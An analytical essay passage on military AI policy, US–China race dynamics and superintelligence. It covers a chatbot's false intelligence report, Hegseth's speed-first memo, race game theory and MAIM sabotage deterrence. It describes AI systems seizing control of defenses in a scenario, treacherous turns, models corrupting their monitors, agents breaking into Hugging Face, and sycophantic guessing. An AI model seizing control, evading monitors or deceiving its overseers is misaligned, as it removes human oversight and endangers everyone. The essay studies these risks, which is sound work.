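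If the account is right, both kinds of control were in place. People made every decision about force, including calling off the operation. Anyone could also have switched off the chatbot, but this would not have helped once the report was in circulation. Directive 3000.09 would not have applied, even under CSIS's broader proposed definition, unless the Pentagon counts an analyst's chatbot as part of a weapon. The missing safeguard was a way for readers to see where the claim had come from. CNN reported that military and intelligence organizations use different systems and procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

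Three Democratic senators with oversight of defense and intelligence, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Besides the ship incident, their letter cited the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that February, which killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note before the strike and that its systems did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The senators blamed both incidents on the Pentagon putting speed ahead of governance. They also wanted standards to keep all AI-generated errors out of circulated intelligence, although no one has managed to keep out all human errors.

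Military leaders had been describing a related danger from adversaries. In August, before the story broke, Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). In the ship case, the false information came from an analyst at Bradley's own command who was apparently trying to do the job well.

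Critics of AI safety research made the most of the incident. The story appeared ten days after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over fears of human extinction, and Biddle complained in The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. He stressed that the model had misled the military "under direct human supervision." According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in the Guardian, arguing that unreliable AI in high-stakes settings is a more immediate danger than superintelligence. The Slashdot headline misdates the incident by several months. Émile Torres, a philosopher who thinks even "safe" superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction,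 went further in *AI Almost Started World War III with China* (2026) and called for shutting the systems down.

Biddle is right that nothing in the reports suggests a chatbot with aims of its own. In the terms used earlier, it was unreliable rather than misaligned. But alignment research offers one explanation for why chatbots give confident wrong answers. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that developers train and grade models in a way that rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should guess only when it is more than 75 percent sure. For a claim that might lead to the boarding of a Chinese ship, the penalty should be far higher. On this view, the mistake came partly from a badly chosen objective, as with the robotic arm that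 learned to look as if it was grasping.

People have also made this mistake without AI. In 1993 American intelligence concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China still resents the episode, but nobody fired a shot, and the two governments had time to argue and agree on a search. In 2026 planes took off because of one analyst's work with a chatbot, and officials stopped the operation only just before it was due to begin.

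## The argument that moving slowly is the greater risk

The haste that the three senators complained about after the Chinese ship incident was official Pentagon policy. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memo telling commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It is the clearest official statement of an argument that defense officials and companies have made for years. They accept that a flawed AI system may do harm, but think a rival with better AI would do more.

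### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, and he started seven projects to show what he means. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution." Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years." Ender's Foundry works on simulation, and Project Grant works on deterrence. GenAI.mil gives commercial models to three million military and civilian staff, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

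Most of the orders came with a deadline:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Justify any refusal to share data with the Pentagon's AI office | 7 days |
| Deploy the latest commercial models | 30 days after public release |
| Choose at least three more projects in each service, command and agency | 30 days |
| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | 90 days |
| Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | 180 days |
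| Demonstrate each of the seven projects to a user | 6 months |

A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. He asked for metrics on how fast offices deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for missions, but not for a count of errors or accidents.

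The 30-day rule is the hardest to reconcile with the Pentagon's testing tradition. Testers would need to run 1,000 trials a day to complete, in 30 days, the 30,000 failure-free trials that the strictest safety grade requires. Hegseth justifies the rule by saying that models improve so quickly that the department cannot work with ones that are "months or years old."

### What "imperfect alignment" means

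Hegseth never defined "alignment." Elsewhere in the memo, he used "align" to mean consistency with a policy or document. He described the strategy as "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan and required existing guidance to align with the memo. He may therefore have meant that officials should not wait until every office agrees. This reading fits the sentence after his remark about alignment, in which he ordered metrics for the speed of deployment.

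"Alignment" somewhat more likely has the researchers' meaning here, because the sentence compares two kinds of risk in fielding AI, and by 2026 "alignment" was the usual word for one of them. But which meaning is right matters less than it seems to, because the same memo tells officials to remove testing requirements, and testing is how the Pentagon would find a misaligned system.

If Hegseth did mean it in the researchers' sense, "imperfect" is an odd word, because it suggests a small shortfall, like a radar that misses one aircraft in 20. The targeting model that learned to look for camouflage netting had the wrong objective, which is a different kind of fault. Khlaaf and West's complaint about AI companies also applies to Hegseth, who accepted a risk without stating how much of it would be too much.

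Defense readers mostly treated the memo as instructions. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explained to contractors what the memo and its two companions would mean for their business. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quoted the alignment sentence as evidence that the Pentagon now treats delay as a strategic risk. In April, the Department of the Air Force followed with its own *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, in which Secretary Troy Meink called success "not optional" and told every leader "to dismantle barriers."

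In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University saw a larger change in the rollout, including a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority." Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, academics who work on the dangers of AI, are more critical. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they complain that the administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned.

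### An older argument and the people who sell it

The Pentagon launched its first AI strategy in February 2019, a day after a White House order on AI, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019). The strategy, finished in 2018, warned that a military that failed to adopt AI would be left with obsolete systems. It also called for the United States to lead in military ethics and AI safety. A second strategy, in November 2023, aimed to "scale advanced capabilities for use across the enterprise," in the words of the Department of the Air Force. Officials had wanted speed for years, but Hegseth was the first to state so plainly which goal should give way.

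Writers in defense journals had already gone further. In a 2017 article in the Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, the retired general John Allen and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, described "hyperwar," fighting so fast that people would make almost none of the decisions. In their account, a military that kept people in every decision would lose such a war.

Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon have often repeated this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* covers both their statements and their contracts. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that most rapidly and effectively brings new technology into warfighting "wins." The day after attending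 Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that America "Must Win the AI War." Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion during the period Transformer covers, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million in 2022.

In a 2025 TED talk, Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, imagined a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which American forces run out of munitions. He proposed autonomous weapons that factories can mass-produce, like those Anduril makes.

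A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and officers without one have also made Luckey's claim about munitions. But it is a good reason to check the numbers, because the companies' customers mostly can't observe Chinese military AI for themselves. Transformer also discloses an interest of its own, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for much alignment research.

Wang's position was more complicated than his advertisement suggested. Within a few months, he co-wrote a paper with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on how states might deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Rendall and colleagues quote the paper's warning that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" because falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

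The case for speed depends on four premises:

- Rivals will not slow down if the United States does.
- The first military to field AI gains a lasting advantage.
- Care costs speed.
- Falling behind would do more harm than flawed systems do.

### What Chinese officers write about control

To judge how much risk the People's Liberation Army (PLA) will accept, American officials can read what its officers publish. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, published in the Pentagon's *Joint Force Quarterly*, the Japanese colonel Takagi (2025) reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the army's official newspaper, PLA Daily, ran in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed "intelligentization," the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces.

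Many of the worries PLA authors raised would be familiar to an American reader. They warned that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions, that biased training data might cause malfunctions, and that operations might move too fast for political leaders and escalate a crisis. Some wanted to keep a human in the loop. But they did not recommend waiting. They expected AI to create new forms of warfare, and they repeated a saying that first-class armies design wars while second-class armies respond to them.

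Other surveys of Chinese writing found similar concerns. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown's CSET, reports that many of the experts whose articles CSET analyzed had misgivings about using systems that weren't trustworthy enough. They feared attacks on friendly forces and civilian deaths, and noted that such systems might also fight less well. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports that in more than 50 academic articles, many Chinese defense experts feared uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

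*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article in PLA Daily, reads much like writing on AI alignment. It asked whether people could supervise a machine more capable than themselves. Rong and Hu both teach at China's National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on how rarely a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, as well as the 2024 wargames played by language models. They thought technology gaps between countries would probably lead someone to field immature weapons, and wrote that AI "must be 'aligned' to human values." They also wanted China to study the technology to avoid falling behind, and to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy that had it.

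The article's translator found no visible follow-up, and PLA writers moved on to practical matters such as using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the concern about control remained. *Beijing's AI anxiety* (Monexus News, 2026) reports that PLA Daily warned commanders in June 2026 about "AI sycophancy," the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Safety researchers had been studying the same fault in American chatbots.

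Official statements deserve less weight. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a spokesman for China's defense ministry, Jiang Bin, called for human control of all relevant weapons to avoid "technological runaway." He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American models, and could sound responsible without giving anything up. The same month, MLex reported a Chinese statement opposing the use of AI to seek "absolute military superiority," an easy position for a country that believes it is behind.

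The PLA's purchasing is better evidence than its theorists' writing, because buying costs money. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 for AI-related command, intelligence and targeting technology. The requests do not prove that working systems followed, but the PLA evidently was not waiting for its theorists to solve the control problem. Chinese observers also paid close attention to the war with Iran. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that PLA Daily concluded from the American campaign that China should integrate AI faster.

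So the first premise is mostly right about the military use of AI, since China is unlikely to stop if the United States does. But China may move more slowly on uses that its own officers distrust, such as letting a machine choose when to fire, and an American promise of restraint on those uses might have some value.

The premise is much weaker for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is what many people mean by "the AI race." China's AI+ plan, its main AI blueprint, sets targets for adoption across the economy (70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030) but does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but a leader of Alibaba's model team said in January 2026 that American laboratories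 had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. Nobody outside China can rule out a secret military project. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who has done most to dispute the race story, acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector.

The United States and China each use the other as a reason to hurry. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Lawfare's podcast that Americans worry China is catching up, while Chinese experts worry that it is still behind and that the gap may be growing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleague Stephen Cave had feared something similar in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of talking as if there were one, and argued that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe the development of powerful AI in ways that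 made cooperation easier.

### How long a lead lasts

Hegseth's 30-day rule is hard to reconcile with the second premise. If a model is out of date within months, the advantage of fielding it first also lasts only months. The rule covers models that companies have already released to the public, so rivals may also be using them or training their own models on the outputs. The Pentagon could still have a lasting lead in things that are harder to copy, such as combat data, trained staff and the habit of updating quickly. Hegseth relies on some of these in the memo, and they are the stronger part of his case.

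Takagi thinks that wars depend on too many things for one technology to decide them, and that AI enthusiasts in any army may be repeating a mistake from the 1920s. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and his followers held that bombers alone could win wars by terrifying civilians. Takagi notes that in the Second World War no country surrendered because of bombing alone, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns.

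People who expect superintelligence hold a stronger version of the premise. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the first country to build it would dominate all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument and examines what it would require. The jump in capability would have to be very sudden, since a gradual one would let others keep up or intervene. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a weaker state could still threaten retaliation.

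They then argue that these same conditions make racing dangerous. If rivals understand that one country is about to gain control over them, they have reason to attack its data centers first. If they can steal the research instead, the lead disappears. An advance too sudden for rivals to match would also leave engineers little time to learn how to control the system. A country could avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but satellites and supply chains would probably reveal it.

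Aschenbrenner's reply was that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues find this too hopeful because it assumes that China would not attack first and that the leading country would choose to slow down. However, they are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a preventive war would happen, partly because many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. If so, war is less likely, but those officials are also less likely to take the danger of losing control of AI seriously.

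### How a race changes the choice of safety

Safety researchers largely accept that precautions slow development, and their best-known model of an AI race is built on that assumption. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

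Teams also feel some enmity *e* toward one another. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

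*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With *μ* = 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The teams in the model take risks because they fear losing to each other, and the more they fear it, the more risk they take. None of them wants a disaster or is careless by temperament. In these terms, an advertisement that tells a president he must win the AI war is an attempt to raise *e*.

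Knowing more about competitors can also increase the risk. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team can see both teams' capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might sometimes do better to keep their progress secret, although they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Katzke and Futerman want states to verify that nobody is building superintelligence. The two proposals are compatible only if inspectors can confirm that a country has no such project without revealing how capable its other AI is.

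The race in the model has a finish line, unlike the Pentagon's, which Hegseth expects to continue "for the foreseeable future." In a race that lasts for years, a failure can slow a competitor down. For years after the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot units were not allowed to fire on their own. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An extra month of testing may save time if it prevents such a pause.

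Some security analysts reach the same conclusion without using a model. CSET advised Washington to preserve its lead over China while minimizing "the impulse to race toward unpredictable, unproven weapons systems."

### The price of a failure

An example with invented numbers shows what the fourth premise depends on. Suppose that moving fast cuts the chance of falling behind a rival from 30 to 10 percent but raises the chance of a serious AI failure from 2 to 6 percent. If falling behind would cause 100 units of harm, moving fast prevents 20 units on average. It also adds 4 percent of the harm a failure would cause, which comes to 20 units if a failure would cause 500. In this example, moving fast is the better choice only if a failure would be less than five times as bad as falling behind.

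| Cost of a serious failure | Average loss when moving slowly | Average loss when moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 16 |
| 500 | 40 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 130 | 310 |

The two communities could agree on all four probabilities and still disagree about what to do, because they may picture different failures. An officer who hears "serious failure" may think of the F-18 over Iraq or a lost battle. A lost war over Taiwan would be worse than either, so the officer chooses speed. An alignment researcher may think of a system that nobody can switch off. If the worst case is human extinction, the harm from failure is far above 500, and speed is a bad choice even when the added risk is a small fraction of 4 percent.

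They also differ on whose harm to count. Suppose a failure does 2,000 units of harm, a fifth of it to the United States and the rest to civilians and governments elsewhere. An American official who counts only the American share puts the harm at 400, so speed looks better. If everyone is counted, speed raises the average loss from 70 to 130. A defense official can fairly answer that American weakness would also hurt people elsewhere, starting with the Taiwanese, so the 100 units assigned to that harm should be larger as well.

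The probabilities matter more if rivals respond. If China speeds up because the United States does, moving faster might cut the US chance of falling behind only from 30 to 25 percent. That lowers the expected loss from falling behind by 5 units, so speed is the worse choice if a failure would do more than 125 units of harm.

A single calculation for the whole department is also the wrong way to decide. A chatbot on GenAI.mil that drafts a travel form badly wastes ten minutes of somebody's time, so moving fast there is sensible. An agent that helps select targets can kill people, and one that helps warn of a nuclear attack can do far more harm. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment covers all of them. He could have kept most of his deadlines and set a later one for the few uses where failure would do enormous harm.

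Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government knowingly takes an extreme risk. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ending in a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers domination by China as bad as extinction, so it builds. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view about the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take any chance of ending humanity.

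Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that fears war, loss of control and a coup at home would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, as long as it trusts the others to hold back. They do not ask governments to think like Compton. In their illustration, each of two states gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best to make the same choice it expects its rival to make.

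If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *q*, these numbers give it an expected payoff of 10*q* from restraint and 1 + *q* from racing. Restraint is therefore better whenever *q* is above one ninth, or only about 11 percent. But this result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for winning the race alone. If that payoff were 9, the state would need to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival, and if it were 11, racing would always be better. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mostly about that number. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

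### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier," which asked for help with the same problem. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter.

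Its signers asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted an international effort to develop technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They believed their companies might be close to automating AI research, and they could not predict how much that would speed up development.

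The companies were in much the same position as the teams in the race model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He was helping to run one of the companies setting the pace, which had released GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

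*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, called the letter the most important in years. According to The AI Daily Brief, others thought it naive about China or suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. Critics also asked why an industry that could stop its own work wanted Washington to stop it. One answer, based on the race model, is that a company that stops alone lets a less careful competitor win. The Pentagon's first premise is the same argument applied to China instead of other laboratories, so people who accept it from Anthropic need to explain why they reject it from Hegseth. The best explanation is that the signers asked for a way to slow everyone down together, while Hegseth treated the race as unchangeable.

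President Trump was not persuaded. In September he said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

### What policy the race argument has produced

Both parties have used the race with China to justify their AI policies, even when those policies conflicted. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible lead.

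Under Trump, several officials rejected the idea that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack." By that definition, selling chips to China can help the United States win, and the administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the sales as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently acted as though it were in a race. The administration still used the race to justify removing regulatory barriers at home and discouraging state AI laws.

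Companies have also used this argument against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used.

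The boldest proposal came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Congress did not adopt it. Some security scholars would rather seek arrangements between the rivals. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as unsuited to AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

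The race argument has also affected people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance." A Chinese participant complained that this opening line made it very hard for people there to argue for safety guardrails.

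## Superintelligence as a weapon and as an actor

A government that races for "global dominance" in AI assumes that it will control whatever it builds. That assumption is usually reasonable for a drone or a chatbot, but much less safe for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Security writers tend to picture superintelligence as something a state holds, like a more powerful nuclear arsenal, while alignment researchers tend to picture an agent that has its own aims and may not obey the state that built it.

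Scholars of international relations call the world "anarchic" because no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with superintelligence could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. If the superintelligence escaped control, it might be at the top instead.

| | A capability that a state holds | An agent with aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The rival government | The system, whoever built it |
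| Winning | Getting it first and keeping the lead | Keeping control of it, or not building it |
| Most dangerous project | The rival's | Any project, including one's own |
| Effect of secrecy | Protects the lead | Hides warning signs from people who could help |

Suppose an American company trains a superintelligent system two years before any Chinese company can. The United States has won if the system is a capability, but if it is an agent, nobody can tell who has won without knowing its goals, and Americans could lose along with everyone else. Both views could also be right at different times, since a state might control such a system for a while and then lose control of it.

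### Zweibelson's three tribes

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) describes superintelligence to military readers as both a weapon and an actor. Zweibelson, a combat veteran who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, wrote the article for Marine Corps University Press in a personal capacity. He uses "AGI" for machines that far exceed human abilities, which most writers would call superintelligence.

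The article opens with a story in which American and Chinese systems make their countries rich. The American system asks for control of the nation's defenses, saying that only it can stop a Chinese attack, and in May 2030 it takes control. The Chinese system responds within 12 hours, and the two systems invisibly destroy each other and the technology that people depended on. Humanity is left living as it did in the seventeenth century, and neither side is sure who won.

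Zweibelson sorts opinion on AI into three "tribes." His "boomers" think that AI will run into some limit and remain a tool that people control. "Doomers" expect an apocalypse. "Groomers," among whom he counts Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, think that nobody can stop AGI but that careful management could bring a paradise. (In Silicon Valley, "boomer" more often means an enthusiast who wants AI to go faster.)

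The second tribe, the doomers, is the least coherent because it combines people who disagree on the question that matters most for policy, which is whether to speed up or slow down. Zweibelson defines a doomer as someone who fears either that an authoritarian regime will win the race and use AGI against the rest of the world, or that AGI itself will decide to enslave or destroy humanity. People with the first fear want their own country to hurry, while people with the second usually want everyone to slow down.

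The article's main concept, "techno-eschatology," adapts the game theorist Anatol Rapoport's account of beliefs that history leads to one final war. Zweibelson takes supporting ideas from Nick Bostrom. One is the "singleton," which Zweibelson presents as a superintelligent entity that takes over running a society and then civilization. As one of Zweibelson's endnotes acknowledges, Bostrom's term is broader. It covers any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a human government. With the narrower meaning, readers can easily forget that a few people with a perfectly obedient superintelligence could also rule the world.

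Zweibelson also cites a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which AI experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. He misreports this as one in three experts expecting AI to harm or eliminate humanity.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Zweibelson quotes their analogy of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, from $10 billion up to $1.25 trillion, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

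His own contribution is to explain to officers why their usual comparison to nuclear weapons fails. "Nuclear weapons do as they are told," he writes, whereas AGI could turn against its operators in ways they might not detect. He expects it to fight "phantasmal" wars that destroy a society's shared sense of what is real. In a second story, 80 percent of Taiwanese lose the will to resist China almost overnight, and the remaining 20 percent are people who rarely use computers or social media. The AI in this story is still a weapon because it does what Beijing wants, while the American system in the opening story has become an actor.

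### Winning the race and surviving it

Zweibelson wants the "Free World" to "both win the AGI race and avert existential risks." Whether a country can do both depends on which of his sources is right. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Americans would die whether America or China won, and the only sensible aim is to keep everyone from building superintelligence. Zweibelson mentions a ban modeled on nuclear nonproliferation, which would have to come before anyone succeeds. Such a ban might avert extinction, but it would also end the race he wants the "Free World" to win.

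The two aims are more compatible in Leopold Aschenbrenner's account, in which the leader uses part of its lead to work on safety. Zweibelson agrees, and writes that a lead of three to six months might be too short, while one or two years could give democracies time to slow down before the last step. He therefore recommends export controls, sanctions, secrecy and building the most important infrastructure on American soil.

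Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead of China. If making its system safe takes 12 months, the United States can do the work and still finish first. If it takes 24, the United States has to choose between switching on an unsafe system and letting China catch up. Zweibelson doesn't estimate how long the work would take, but he writes that once AGI arrives, people will be "unable to understand or apply any existing AI alignment techniques." If so, extra months after that point would not help much, and the safety work would have to be done earlier, while the countries were still racing.

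Zweibelson is equally pessimistic about checking the result. He thinks people could not detect what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn," when a system that behaved well while it was weak stops doing so once it is strong. Aschenbrenner proposes having weaker but trusted models watch the stronger one. Zweibelson describes this proposal but adds that a clever model may win over the models watching it.

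He sees another drawback to a long lead. He thinks AGI may be the only emerging threat that could make a nuclear first strike seem justified to some states, and that a country is most vulnerable just before it succeeds in building AGI. A leading country that pauses for a year to work on safety would stay vulnerable for a year longer.

So the two aims are consistent only if the article's milder warnings are true and its stronger ones are false. Zweibelson uses the stronger warnings to persuade officers that the matter is urgent, but his policy depends on the milder ones. He does recognize that winning might only give the Free World "a ring-side ticket to its own destruction."

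### Skeptics in uniform and out

Zweibelson's view is not typical of military writers. He says himself that most theorists expect new technology to change the character of war but not its nature. Takagi, the Japanese colonel who reviewed Chinese military writing for *Joint Force Quarterly*, is closer to that mainstream because he doubts that any one technology decides wars.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen went further in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2023, arguing that a commander must guess at the best explanation of incomplete and deceptive evidence, while machine learning can only generalize from past examples, so more data and computing power would not produce a machine general. This was a serious objection to the systems of 2023. It is weaker now that AI agents have found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw, although finding such a flaw does not require seeing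 through an enemy's deception.

Other skeptics accept that superintelligence may come but doubt that it would let one state dominate the rest. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, a research organization that advises the Pentagon, the political scientist James Fearon considered whether AI could find every missile submarine or build a leak-proof missile defense. He argued that a nuclear power could respond with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike is enough to make a state quick to launch its own weapons, even if it is in no real danger of one.

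The closest parallel to Zweibelson may be the work of Rong and Hu at China's National Defense University. They also asked whether people could supervise a machine smarter than themselves, and they also concluded that their country should study the technology to avoid falling behind. Officers on both sides of the Pacific can apparently accept that superintelligence might escape control and still recommend keeping up with the other side.

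### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other. Hendrycks is a safety researcher and Wang's company sold AI to the Pentagon, so the paper has authors from both communities. It names three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. It also rejects three existing strategies, arguing that leaving AI companies alone would arm terrorists, that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would ban, and that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible to satellites and would invite attack.

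Their alternative begins with deterrence:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others.
2. A state that built it and lost control could destroy all the others.
3. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project, whether they expect it to succeed or fail.
4. They are able to stop it, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage and very hard to protect.
5. Knowing this, no state will make an open bid for superintelligence.

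*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction" (MAD), and argues that the great powers are already in this situation. A rival would start with espionage, then covertly degrade the training of a model, then openly launch cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, and then bomb them. As a last resort, it would widen the conflict, for example by threatening targets unrelated to AI. Burying a datacenter for protection could make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

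The first two steps let an official support the plan without choosing between the views of superintelligence as a weapon and as an actor. An official who fears Chinese power and one who fears an AI escaping human control can both support sabotaging a Chinese project. They would disagree about stopping an American project, which only the second official has a reason to do and which MAIM leaves to China.

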